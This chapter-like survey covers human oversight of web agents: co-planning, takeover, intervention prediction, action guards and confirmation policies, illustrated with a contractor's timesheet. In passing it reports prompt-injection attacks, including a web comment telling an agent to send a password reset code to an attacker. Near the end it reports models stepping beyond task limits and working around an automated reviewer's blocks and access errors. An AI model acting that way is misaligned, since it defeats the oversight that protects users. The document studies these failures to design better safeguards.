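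If a request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question first. It then writes a plan in which every step has a title, some details and the name of the agent responsible. A plan for the timesheet might look like this:

1. WebSurfer: Collect the week's meetings. Open the calendar and note the date, length and title of each one.
2. WebSurfer: Fill in the timesheet. Add a row for each meeting and choose the client.
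3. WebSurfer: Submit the timesheet.

The contractor can rewrite, add, delete or reorder steps, or type what she wants changed. For example, she might add "Leave the client blank if the calendar doesn't list one" to step 2. The Orchestrator updates the plan with her edits and shows it to her again. It starts work only when she accepts.

Mozannar and colleagues expected co-planning to clear up vague requests before the agent spends minutes or hours on the wrong thing. It also lets users contribute what they know. For example, someone who wants a charger for a Surface laptop may know that only Microsoft's site sells the official one, while the agent would have looked on Amazon. The plans are written in ordinary sentences because users can read and edit them more easily than program code. But a plan cannot branch. The contractor's rule about blank clients is a branch, so she has to write it into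 step 2 and hope that the agent follows it.

Before each new instruction, the Orchestrator checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If it doesn't, the Orchestrator writes a new plan and asks the user to approve it. For example, if the timesheet site is down, the agent might propose emailing the hours to the clients instead. The contractor would see this in the new plan and could reject it before any email goes out. Replanning also helped in security tests where the researchers planted malicious instructions and fake pop-ups in pages and files. In 14 of the scenarios they list, the agent responded by drawing up a new plan and waiting for approval.

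However, the user doesn't see every change in the agent's approach. WebSurfer can take several actions within one step and change its approach without going back to the Orchestrator, and Mozannar and colleagues often saw agents do more than a step described. The plans were also short, with a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks. If the agent starts guessing clients from the email addresses in the calendar invitations, it is still on step 2, so the contractor gets no new plan to review.

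The researchers also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each, on tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Seven of them edited plans beforehand, mostly to add personal preferences, and four said that the agent followed plans faithfully. The agent handled changes during the task less reliably. Three people were disappointed that it had not adopted their changes, and three wanted to see more clearly what had changed in a plan. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves, but this approval also lets the user check that the agent has understood the request.

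In Magentic-UI, a user can save a plan for later. The system writes the plan from the record of the finished task, including the user's messages. The contractor could reuse such a plan every week, and it would already include her rule about blank clients.

### Whether editing a plan leads to well-placed trust

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people judge a plan better when they have worked on it. Each of 248 participants, recruited online, worked through six simulated everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. One group could edit the agent's plans, another could step in while the agent executed them, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither. The agent's original plan was correct for three of the tasks and flawed for the other three.

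Participants had to say whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues then calculated a score for "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches the quality of the plan:

CT = 1 if the person trusts a top-quality plan or distrusts any other plan, and 0 otherwise.

The average was 0.50 or 0.51 in all four groups. A person who trusted all six original plans without reading them would also have scored 0.50. The results for the 63 people who could neither edit nor step in show why the average was so low. The trust figures in this table are calculated from the published scores.

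| Task | Agent's plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book a return flight | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust was high for every task, whether the agent nearly always succeeded or never did. In the currency task, the plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent performed only one action per step, so it always missed one exchange. Even so, almost nine in ten people trusted the plan.

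The score has a weakness because He and colleagues marked people's answers against the quality of the plan, although the question was about the outcome. Trust in the credit card plan therefore counts as misplaced even though the plan usually worked, and trust in the trip plan counts as well placed even though the agent then almost always chose an unsuitable itinerary. The currency task is better evidence than the average because both the plan and the outcome were wrong.

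Even in the currency task, editing the plan helped only a little. The two groups who could edit it scored 0.13 and 0.27, compared with 0.11 and 0.20 for the groups who could not. The share of correct outcomes rose from zero to 10% and 13%. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits also made good plans worse. In the alarm task, average plan quality fell from 5 out of 5 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other, and fewer outcomes were correct.

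Stepping in during execution was more useful in the trip task, where people could reject the unsuitable itinerary, and correct outcomes rose from about 5% to about 22%. Across all six tasks, people who could edit and step in got 56% right, compared with 54% for those who could do neither, a difference that was not statistically significant. The first group also reported more mental effort and less confidence.

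The agent was much weaker than those of 2026, no real money was at risk, and participants had learned the system's unusual rule of one action per step from a short tutorial. He and colleagues suspect that people trusted the flawed plans because they were clearly structured and covered most of the request. A better agent would produce fewer flawed plans, but the remaining ones would probably look just as convincing.

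### Plans that change as the work goes on

He and colleagues' participants could not return to the plan once the agent had started. One of them suggested working in rounds, with a test after each plan and then another look at the plan. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Cocoa*, built a system that works much like this for scientists who keep their project notes in a document editor. (Kevin Feng and Amy Zhang, who both worked on Cocoa, also devised the scale of five user roles from operator to observer.)

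In Cocoa, the agent writes its plan into the document, and the user assigns each step to the agent or to herself. She can run a step, correct its output (for example, by adding a paper the agent missed), and run it again. She can rewrite later steps after seeing the results of earlier ones. The idea comes from computational notebooks, documents in which data scientists run a program piece by piece and look at the output as they go.

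In the timesheet example, the contractor could let the agent collect the meetings and then notice that one entry reads only "Design review, 2 h". She would add a step that she could not have foreseen at the start, "choose the client for the design review", and assign it to herself.

In a lab study with 16 researchers, participants could steer Cocoa better than a chat-based system and found it just as easy to use. Seven researchers then used it for a week in their own work and valued being able to explicitly divide the steps between themselves and the agent. Feng and colleagues object to systems in which users can only interrupt the agent, because users have to keep watching for mistakes. Users who assign a difficult step to themselves don't have to catch the agent's mistakes in it, but this works only for difficulties they can foresee.

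### Taking over the browser and handing it back

A Magentic-UI user can take control immediately by pressing Pause or clicking in the browser view. The screen then shows a notice that she is in control and should tell the agent about any changes. When she has finished, she sends a message and the agent continues.

The agent can hand over control too. Magentic-UI's browser is separate from the user's own and has none of her saved logins, so the contractor would have to sign in to the timesheet site herself. The agent also asks the user to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out automated programs, and to answer questions that come up during the task. The Orchestrator decides when to involve the user based partly on a short written description of her, which includes an instruction to try the other agents first. The researchers had no data on the right moment to interrupt someone,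 so they arrived at this wording by trying out the system.

In a study with 12 people, eight took over because the agent was slow or otherwise held them up, and seven because they thought it had made a mistake. It had looked up Monday prices for someone who wanted a weekend, and searched for hotels on a blog instead of a travel site. Some took over because they wanted to make a decision themselves or look at something else on the page. Four asked for a way to change an earlier step and have the agent continue from there, since they had not always been watching when it went wrong. Nine found the system easy to use, but only five said they would like to use it frequently.

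### What the agent has to read again

After a person takes over, the agent's last view of the page is out of date. The loop that Aggarwal and Welleck describe has no term for a person's actions, so a developer has to add them. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) does this by writing the work as one sequence, τ = [a_1, a_2, …, a_T], in which each action a_t comes from either the agent or the person. With this record, the agent can use the person's actions as well as the current state of the page.

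In practice, the agent should first discard any actions it had lined up before the takeover. It should then look at the page again. One screenshot may not be enough, because it shows only the visible part of the page. If the contractor corrected row 3 and then scrolled to row 15, the agent would see no sign of her correction. Several things can go wrong if the agent continues with old information:

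- It may not know the new values in the fields. When it next fills in the row, it could put back the client that she has just corrected.
- Fields and buttons may have moved. If she inserted a row, a click aimed at the old position of row 8 now lands in row 7.
- She may have finished a step that is still on its plan. If she submitted the timesheet herself, the agent could submit it a second time.
- It may not know why she made a change. She could have meant that only this design review was for Harbour Books, or that all of them were.

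The agent can avoid the first three failures by rereading the whole form, including its status, and comparing it with the plan. The page cannot show the contractor's reasons, so she has to explain them or the agent has to ask. Magentic-UI's notice is therefore useful, but it is a weak safeguard against the other failures because people who have just fixed a cell may not think to mention it. Mozannar and colleagues did not test how their agent handles changes that users don't mention.

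There is a little evidence that a record of the person's actions helps. Guo and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's model, predict when a user would step in. Its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 76.3% when they removed the user's earlier actions from its input. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 59 steps, in which case the difference would be three steps. Predicting when a user will step in is also a different task from continuing the work.

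### Magentic-UI with simulated users

Mozannar and colleagues measured how much agents benefit from a person's help by having a language model play the person's role. They used 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of research questions with one correct answer each. One question asks the agent to treat the database number for a group of fungi as a book's ISBN and compute its check digit. Working alone, agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 30.3% of the questions correctly.

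The researchers tried two simulated users. Both commented on the agent's plan, helped when it asked, and gave an answer themselves if the agent produced none. One ran on o4-mini, a more capable model than GPT-4o on many tasks. With its help, the share of correct answers rose to 42.6%. The agent asked for help in 4.3% of tasks, an average of 1.7 times in each. The other ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for solving each question. With its help, the share rose to 51.9%, and the agent asked for help in 10% of tasks, usually once. People working without an agent answer 92% of GAIA's questions correctly.

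Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even light help can improve results considerably, but the agent's requests for help cannot account for most of the improvement. With the more capable user, the agent solved 20 more questions than it had alone but asked for help with only seven. The rest of the gain must have come from comments on the plan, answers the simulated user supplied, or chance. With the better-informed user, the agent solved 35 more questions and asked for help with 16, and the simulated user supplied the final answer to 29. If most of those 29 answers were right, the user did much of the work instead of guiding the agent. This user also gave away the answer, despite instructions not to, in 6% of the tasks that the agent answered itself.

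The researchers call their figures a lower bound, because real users can step in at any time, not only when the agent asks. But the figures could be too high, because the simulated user reads every plan and always replies. By contrast, most participants in He and colleagues' study trusted a plan that led the agent to miss one of two currency exchanges.

### Four styles of stepping in

Guo and colleagues recorded when people step in. They asked 20 people aged 20 to 30 to each do 20 web tasks with CowPilot, a browser extension that highlights the agent's next action and lets the user pause it or take over. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and participants chose the other ten. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, covers 400 tasks and, by the researchers' count, more than 4,200 actions, 1,476 of them by people. The number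 of human actions is hard to reconcile with their per-task averages, which add up to only about 500.

Participants stepped in when the agent clicked on the wrong thing, kept repeating itself, or could not handle a drop-down menu or a CAPTCHA. Some took over early because they feared a mistake they could not undo. Others had left something out of the request. One person who wanted toothpaste thought of the brand only after seeing what the agent was about to buy. These cases support Cocoa's approach, since people often find out what they want during the task.

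Guo and colleagues measured how often each participant stepped in, how much of the work the participant then did, and how late in the task this happened. They also calculated a handback rate, the share of interventions after which the agent took at least one more action. They then used a clustering program to sort the 20 participants into four groups by these measures.

| Style | How people stepped in | How the contractor might do it |
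|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | Lets the agent fill in the whole timesheet |
| Collaborative | Selectively and fairly early, then handed control back | Corrects the client in one row and lets the agent carry on |
| Hands-on | Often and for many steps, sometimes handing control back | Takes turns with the agent from row to row |
| Takeover | Seldom and late, then kept control | Waits until most rows are full, then finishes and submits the timesheet herself |

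The researchers set the program to form four groups, so the data do not show that exactly four styles exist. The groups average only five members each. Participants could also try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so some attempts that went badly may be missing.

### Predicting when a person will step in

An agent that asks about every row is a nuisance, and one that never asks may bill the wrong client. Guo and colleagues trained language models to find the right moments by predicting interventions. Before each action, the model estimates

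p(y_t = 1 | o_t, â_t, τ_{t−1})

where y_t is 1 if the person steps in at step t, o_t is the current page, â_t is the action the agent proposes and τ_{t−1} is the history of the task. The model then has the agent either continue or ask the user.

Suppose the agent is about to enter Northgate Dental as the client for the design review, and the contractor has often corrected such rows before. The model predicts that she will step in, so the agent asks her which client the review was for before it fills in the cell. She can answer with one word. If the agent had asked before starting the task, the unclear entry would not have come up yet, and if it had waited until submission, she would have had to find the mistake among fifteen rows.

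A developer can also use Horvitz's threshold to decide when the agent should ask a question, by comparing the trouble a necessary question saves with the trouble an unnecessary one causes. If the first is four times the second, the agent should ask whenever the probability that the question is necessary exceeds 0.2. Guo and colleagues' models do not account for this trade-off.

The predictions are not very good yet. The researchers tested the models on 251 steps, and people had stepped in at 37 of them. The best trained model, a version of Google's Gemma, caught eight of these interventions and raised eight false alarms. It was right at 85.3% of steps, the same score as a program that never asks the user. Before training, the same model asked at almost every step and was right at 23.9%. Most of the gain of 61.4 percentage points, which Guo and colleagues report as a 61.4% improvement, came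 from asking less often. An untrained Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and allowed to reason, caught 21 interventions but raised 74 false alarms. That might be the better choice before a payment, but so many false alarms would be very annoying in a restaurant search.

Because plain accuracy rewards a model for never asking, the researchers also calculate a "Perfect Timing Score" for each intervention:

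PTS = σ(I − Σ 0.2·d_i²) / σ(1)

I is 1 if the model asks at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise. Each d_i is the number of steps between an earlier false alarm and the real intervention, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model that asks at the right step scores 1, and a single false alarm two steps earlier lowers the score to 0.75. The trained Gemma model averaged 0.303, barely above the 0.293 for an untrained Claude 4 Sonnet. The printed formula would give 0.68 to a model that never asks, but the researchers report 0, so their calculation must include an unstated rule.

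They then tested the predictions in PlowPilot, a version of CowPilot that asked for the user's input only when the model predicted that the user would step in. Four of the original participants and 12 new ones took part. On six questions about matters such as effort, control and speed, their ratings were on average 36.8% better than those for CowPilot. The rating for speed, for example, rose from 4.05 to 5.25 out of 7.

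This is encouraging, but most of the 16 people had never used CowPilot, so the comparison is largely between different people's opinions. The researchers combined the new and returning participants because they found no significant difference between them, but for two of the six questions they report only that the p-value was above 0.01, so the difference could still be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The questionnaire measured how people felt about the agent, and people can be pleased with an agent that interrupts them less even if it makes just as many mistakes.

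### Whether the person ought to step in

A prediction that the contractor will step in is different from a judgement that she should. Let q be the probability that the agent has made an error, n the probability that she notices it and steps in, and f the probability that she steps in when nothing is wrong. Then

p = q·n + (1 − q)·f

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent chooses the wrong client in 10% of unclear rows, and that the contractor notices one in five of these errors and steps in at 1% of correct rows. Then p is 0.029. Suppose the agent also misspells 5% of project names, and she notices 90% of the misspellings because they are easy to see. For project names, p is about 0.055. The model would be more likely to trigger a question about the spelling than about the client, although the wrong client is twice as common and does much more harm. It learns to trigger questions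 about errors that people already catch, although she needs the most help with the ones she misses.

An intervention does not prove that the agent was wrong, either. Many of He and colleagues' participants changed plans that were already correct, and a model trained on their behaviour would learn to interrupt at the same points. The predictions could also change the behaviour they are based on. PlowPilot's users liked not having to watch all the time, but people who watch less will make fewer unprompted corrections. If developers train the next model on those sessions, the missing corrections will look like approval.

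Hands-off users show this problem most clearly. Guo and colleagues excluded them from training and testing because they never stepped in, and a model that learned only from them would never ask anything. A contractor who works this way may have an agent that gets every client right, or she may be sending out wrong timesheets every week. Her record of interventions is empty either way, so someone would have to check the finished timesheets against the work she did for each client to find out which is true.

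## Which actions the agent must ask about

Models that predict when a person will step in learn mostly about errors that people already notice. A developer can instead decide when the agent should ask based on what each action would do. The agent then performs some actions by itself, asks for confirmation before others, and leaves the rest to the person. The timesheet agent could read the calendar without asking, ask for confirmation before submitting the week's timesheet, and leave the contractor to type her own password.

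Many products also refuse some actions altogether. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the company's early browser agent refused high-risk tasks, asked before critical actions and ran under systems that monitored for threats. A system with all these classes can sort an action in four steps:

1. If a rule forbids the action or reserves it for the person, the agent stops or hands over control.
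2. If a fixed rule requires confirmation, the agent asks.
3. If no fixed rule settles the matter, an AI model judges whether this particular action needs confirmation.
4. The agent performs whatever remains.

Fixed rules are predictable, but they often ignore circumstances such as the recipient or the amount. A model can consider these, though it can also misjudge them. Most of the systems described below use both rules and a model.

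### A draft, a sent email and an invitation

Suppose the contractor asks her agent to write to a client about a meeting. The agent could save a draft, send the email, or create a calendar event and invite the client. She can delete a draft before anyone sees it, but she can't remove a sent email from the client's mailbox. She can delete the invitation too, but the client will already have received it. WebMCP's developers had this problem with reversibility hints. An action should therefore count as reversible only if she can undo its effects, including any it may have beyond the page.

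Creating a calendar event affects other people only if it has guests, who receive an invitation. Without guests, the event is a private note, though it looks almost the same on the screen. A single rule for "creating events" would either interrupt the user over every note or let invitations go out without asking, so the agent has to check the guest field.

A financial commitment is easier to recognize on a checkout page than in an email. An email saying "We accept your quote of $4,000" commits the contractor to a payment, even though there is no payment form. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of a safety reviewer in which "financial commitments" include entering agreements as well as spending money.

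Credentials need their own rule, even though signing in is free, usually affects nobody else, and can be undone by signing out. A login gives the agent access to everything behind it, so one approval can make many later actions possible. An email can also give credentials away. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product the company has since retired, warns that a malicious comment on a website could contain instructions for the agent to find a password reset code in the user's mail and send it to an attacker.

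An agent can be unsure what the user wants with any action. If the contractor has two clients called Anna, the agent can guess which one she means when it drafts an email and let her correct the name, but it should ask before sending. "Which Anna?" is a better question than "Send this email?" because she has to think about the recipient to answer it.

| Criterion | Draft email | Sent email | Invitation to other people |
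|---|---|---|---|
| Can she undo the effects? | Yes | No | Only on her own calendar |
| Does it affect others? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it involve money? | Not yet | If it accepts a price or an order | If it books a paid room or service |
| Does it expose credentials? | Not to the recipient | If it contains a code or password | If the description contains one |
| What if the agent is in doubt? | It can guess and mark the guess | It should ask first | It should ask first |
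| Class | Perform | Confirm | Confirm |

### Magentic-UI's action guards

Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research agent, puts a check called an action guard between the agent's proposal and its execution. As Mozannar and colleagues explain, the developer gives every type of action one of three labels:

- "Always irreversible", for example uploading a file. The system asks the user.
- "Never irreversible", for example scrolling. The system carries out the action.
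- "Maybe irreversible", for example clicking a button. A language model with its own instructions judges whether the user has to approve.

When a guard requires approval, the user can only approve or disapprove the action. Users can also list the websites that the agent may visit, and the agent then needs their explicit approval for any other site.

For the timesheet, the system would scroll through the calendar without asking and would request approval to upload a receipt. The developer's labels cover both of these actions, but clicks are harder to label in advance. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a click carries little meaning in itself but can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. "Add row" and "Submit week" are both clicks, so the language model has to tell them apart and decide whether to ask before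 submitting the week, which is the most important action for the contractor.

Even a judge that recognizes every "Submit" button would miss the wrong client. When the agent enters Northgate Dental for the design review, the contractor can still change the entry, so a guard against irreversible actions would not stop the agent there. The guard should stop it at the click on "Submit week", but by then the mistake is one cell among fifteen rows, and the contractor will find it only if the approval request draws her attention to it.

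### The rules of three commercial agents

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published rules for their browser agents. OpenAI's are in the system cards for the models behind its products, Anthropic's are in its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, and Google's are in its *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Each company has a different rule for purchases.

| Action | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude in Chrome | Google, auto browse |
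|---|---|---|---|
| Making a purchase | Asks for approval | Prohibited | May ask the user to complete it |
| Sending a message | Asks before "certain communications" | Depends on the mode the user has chosen | Aims to ask for confirmation |
| Scheduling an event | Not among the card's examples | Depends on the mode | Aims to ask for confirmation |
| Creating an account | Not among the card's examples | Prohibited | May ask the user to do it |
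| Deleting files or emails permanently | Not among the card's examples | Prohibited | Aims to ask before modifying the user's data |

OpenAI gives its model a written confirmation policy, and the model that performs the task also decides when the policy applies. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an OpenAI policy for high-risk actions and a second policy that developers can add for their own product. Because these policies are instructions to the model, OpenAI can change its policy quickly when it finds a problem. But a model that misunderstands an action may also fail to ask about it.

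Anthropic lets the user choose among three modes. In "Manually approve", Claude asks before it acts. In the older version of the side panel, the user approves a plan and the websites it names, and Claude then works within that plan but still asks before sensitive actions. In the newer Cowork version, the user approves each action instead of a plan. "Automatically approve" lets Claude work without asking, and "Skip all approvals" removes the automatic checks as well.

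The automatic mode is the default in the Cowork panel. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a classifier compares each action with the user's original request and blocks it if they don't match. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user, and if it keeps getting blocked, it goes back to asking about every step. This check is likely to stop an email unrelated to the contractor's timesheet, but less likely to stop a timesheet with the wrong client, because she did ask the agent to submit her hours.

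Anthropic's list of actions that need explicit permission in every mode contains changing permission settings, granting authorizations and entering potentially sensitive information, but not sending a message. Anthropic advises users to stay close or switch to manual approval when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name, but users have to remember to do so. The list is also hard to reconcile with the "Skip all approvals" mode, in which Anthropic says Claude doesn't pause to ask.

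Google lists a broader range of actions for which Gemini should ask for confirmation, including starting a task, submitting a web form and opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. Taken literally, the list covers the contractor's timesheet, the sent email and the invitation. But Google writes only that Gemini "aims to" ask, and it includes an unapproved purchase among the possible mistakes. 9to5Google reported that Chrome checks addresses against a fixed list of sensitive sites before the agent may open them, so this step depends less on the model's judgement.

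Google's handover of purchases is close to a confirmation. When the feature launched, 9to5Google (2026) reported that users had to press the buy button themselves, but the agent may already have chosen the product, quantity and delivery address. A user who only presses the button is no better protected against a wrong quantity than she would be by a well-made confirmation dialog. Takeover adds more protection when she also does the step that could go wrong, such as setting the quantity.

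The companies handle logins differently too. Google asks permission before its password manager signs in to a site, and the model doesn't see the password. OpenAI's retired agent paused at a login and asked the user to take over the browser, and OpenAI took no screenshots while the user typed. Claude in Chrome uses the logins already active in the user's browser. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* says that Claude asks before opening financial sites, but that the lists of blocked sites are probably incomplete.

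Supervision is stricter than confirmation because the person must also watch between approvals. OpenAI's retired agent had a "watch mode" that required this on certain sites. Google calls monitoring the most important protection but leaves it to the user. Its assistant Gemini Spark can move a task to a remote browser and continue after the user closes their computer. A remote task stops if a website needs the user to sign in, but otherwise it may run for some time with nobody watching.

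All three companies have written general rules for websites they don't run. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025), a proposal for making sites easier for agents to use, argues that an online bank needs a different approval process from a news article, and that the people who maintain a site should help design it. Maintainers usually know what a button does, whereas the agent's developer has to guess. But a shop may prefer that nothing interrupts a purchase, so it would be unwise to let the site alone decide. The agent's developer could let sites add confirmations to the agent's rules but not remove any.

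### How often agents ask when they should

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card reports how well its agents follow these rules, with scores for three kinds of confirmation during computer use. The three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, scored between 0.98 and 1.00 for financial transactions and 0.98 or 0.99 for high-stakes communication. For general confirmations they scored 0.93 or 0.94, about the same as GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't define the score. If it is the share of cases in which the model asked when it should have, the models failed to ask for about one general confirmation in fifteen.

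OpenAI later tested its models in situations where the rules are harder to apply, using realistic email, sales and project management software with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files. It counted harmful outcomes with and without the confirmation policy. The first column of this table comes from the GPT-5.6 card and the other two from the GPT-6 Astra card.

| Model | Confirmation score for financial transactions | Unauthorized transactions without the policy | With the policy |
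|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not in the July card | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy prevented at least 80% of the unauthorized transactions by the three older models, which is good evidence that written rules change what an agent does. But Luna, which had a perfect score on the earlier test, still made unauthorized transactions in 5.3% of cases on the later one. OpenAI designed the later test to be difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary use, but they show how much a confirmation score depends on how obvious the cases are.

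The policy made less difference to Astra, which had already learned in training to take care with consequential actions. Its overall rate of harmful outcomes fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. Its rate of data disclosure did not fall (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it), possibly because disclosures are harder to recognize than payments. An agent that doesn't realize a file is private won't know that the rule applies.

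These figures measure only harm, so a model could score well by asking about everything. OpenAI was more thorough when it tested Auto-review for "dots", the always-on agents it launched in September 2026. Auto-review is a second model that can block an agent's actions. OpenAI measured how many forbidden actions it caught, using 30 difficult examples in each of six categories, and how often it blocked actions in 5,000 unedited requests from employees. Auto-review did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorized the action, so uncertainty about what the user wants affects the reviewing model as well as the agent.

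Neither Google's help page nor Anthropic's permissions guide gives a figure for how often the agent asks for confirmation. Anthropic has published results on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or email. On its current test, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded without extra safeguards, and none succeeded with them. These results don't measure how often Claude would ask the contractor before sending a legitimate email to the wrong client.

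### When a question is worth the interruption

A developer can compare the loss a question would prevent with the trouble it causes. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the chance that the person notices the error when the agent asks, and c the cost of interrupting her. Without a question, the expected loss is

p × L

With a question, she prevents the loss whenever she notices the error, so the expected cost is

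p × (1 − d) × L + c

The agent should ask if the second amount is smaller than the first, that is, if

p × L × d > c

Unlike Horvitz's p, this probability also covers cases where the user wants the service but the agent gets a detail wrong.

Suppose an interruption costs $0.10, which is six seconds of the contractor's time at $60 an hour. The other numbers in this table are also illustrative. The last two rows use the error rates from the earlier timesheet example.

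| Action | p | L | d | p × L × d | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a purchase | 0.03 | $200 | 0.6 | $3.60 | Yes |
| Set a search filter | 0.05 | $0.50 | 0.6 | $0.015 | No |
| Choose the client for an unclear meeting | 0.10 | $150 | 0.2 | $3.00 | Yes |
| Spell a project name | 0.05 | $0.50 | 0.9 | $0.0225 | No |

The agent asks about the client because its calculation includes the loss. If it used a model that only predicts interventions, it would favour asking about the spelling.

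Nobody knows p or d exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough. The result for the purchase is 36 times the cost of asking, so the agent should still ask even if p were ten times smaller. Asking would stop being worthwhile only if the agent made fewer than one mistake in 1,200 purchases of this size. With p at 0.03 and d at 0.6, a purchase of less than about $5.56 doesn't justify a question. As agents improve, developers can therefore remove confirmations for small matters long before they can remove them for large ones.

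A low chance of noticing errors can rule out a confirmation without making the action any safer. If the contractor approves everything almost without looking, d might be 0.01, and the value of asking about the $200 purchase falls to $0.06. Under the rule, the agent then shouldn't ask, although the expected loss from the purchase is still $6. Since this confirmation doesn't protect her, the developer should improve the dialog, set a spending limit or leave the purchase to her. Approval fatigue can lower d in this way, so a question worth asking in the first week may be useless by the tenth.

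Even a useful confirmation leaves some risk. With d at 0.6, the expected loss from the purchase after asking is $2.40, or $2.50 including the interruption. Suppose the contractor would make a mistake in only 0.5% of such purchases if she did the whole job herself, and that each would take $1 of her time. Her total would be $2, so the agent should leave the purchase to her. For a $20 purchase, the agent should ask for confirmation, because that would cost $0.34 in total, compared with $1.10 if she did it herself. The same kind of action can therefore belong to different classes depending on the amount.

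The calculation leaves out correct actions that the person wrongly rejects. This omission matters because participants in the experiment by He and colleagues often changed correct plans. The calculation also treats c and d as independent, but six seconds may be enough to notice a wrong price and too short to compare fifteen rows with a calendar. If a proper check takes a minute, c is $1, and asking about the purchase is still worthwhile.

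### What a useful confirmation shows

The wording of a confirmation affects both how long it takes to check and how likely the person is to notice an error. "Allow Claude to click Submit?" would tell the contractor almost nothing. A useful dialog for her timesheet might look like this:

```text
Submit these hours?

Northgate Dental     21 h
Harbour Books        17 h

Please check: "Design review, 2 h" is under Northgate Dental.
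The calendar does not name a client.

Both clients will receive their hours immediately.
You cannot withdraw the timesheet yourself.

[Submit]   [Change a row]   [Keep as draft]   [Cancel]
```

The dialog gives the exact hours because the agent may take the action she asked for but get one value wrong. For a purchase, it should show the product, quantity, full price and delivery address. These values should come from the form itself, because if the agent has misread the form, its own summary will probably contain the same mistake.

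The dialog should also name the recipients. For an email, it should show the full address, since the contractor may know two people called Anna, and anyone who will receive a copy. For an invitation, it should list the guests. It should also state specifically what she can't take back, such as "Both clients will receive their hours immediately", because a warning that "this action may have consequences" is too vague to help her.

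The line about the design review is the most important in this example because it shows her where the agent guessed, and she may be able to settle the question in a few seconds. But if the agent is confident in the wrong client, it won't mark the row, and she will have to find the mistake in the list of hours.

If the agent offers only "yes" and "no", as Magentic-UI's guards do, the user must either approve a timesheet that is almost right or stop the task and explain the problem. "Change a row" lets her correct it, and "Keep as draft" lets her ask the client first. Commercial agents offer more than two buttons, but the extra one may serve another purpose. Anthropic's Cowork panel offers "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" and "Deny". With the first, she gets fewer questions later because the agent has more freedom, but none of the three lets her correct the current action.

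### Harm that builds up over several actions

If an agent decides whether to ask about each action separately, small losses can add up to a large one without any review. With the numbers above, checking a $5 purchase is worth $0.09 and the interruption costs $0.10, so the agent doesn't ask. After twenty such orders, it has spent $100 without asking, although checking them together would be worth $1.80. The developer can solve this by having the agent add up the value of checking each action since the last review and ask when the total exceeds the cost of reviewing them together. If that review costs $1, the agent should ask at the twelfth order, when the total reaches $1.08.

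Adding up the rows helps less when the errors have a common cause. Suppose the agent rounds every meeting up to the next half hour, which adds an average of twelve minutes to each of the fifteen rows. Each row looks plausible, and the contractor might approve them all, but her clients would pay for three hours she didn't work. She is more likely to notice if the agent shows the week's total beside the total in her calendar.

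Harmless actions can also combine into a harmful one. An agent may need to read a confidential project name in one client's calendar entry and write a description of the work for another client. Reading and typing are both part of its job, but if it copies the name into the description, it gives away a secret. OpenAI tested dots for this kind of mistake by giving them a series of related tasks in which the limits on what they were allowed to do often changed without an announcement. The testers found that an agent had gone beyond its task in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten.

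OpenAI rated these violations as moderate and found no severe ones. They included carrying information from one task to another and editing a shared document. Some increase was expected, because longer runs give an agent more chances to make a mistake. But if every task had carried the same independent risk, the rate would have risen to only about 14%. The rest of the increase could be chance, or the agent could have lost track of its limits as the series went on. A developer can reduce the risk of the agent losing track by making permissions expire at the end of each task, so that access the contractor granted for one client doesn't carry over to the next.

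An agent may also find another way to reach a result that someone has refused. In one of OpenAI's tests, when Auto-review had just blocked an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In another test, when the software showed a warning or an access error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and no person had refused anything, but the same could happen after a person's refusal. If the contractor declines to submit her timesheet, the agent might email the hours to the client instead. The system should therefore record that she doesn't want the client to receive these hours yet, and check later actions against that decision.

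## Cooperative and autonomous operation compared

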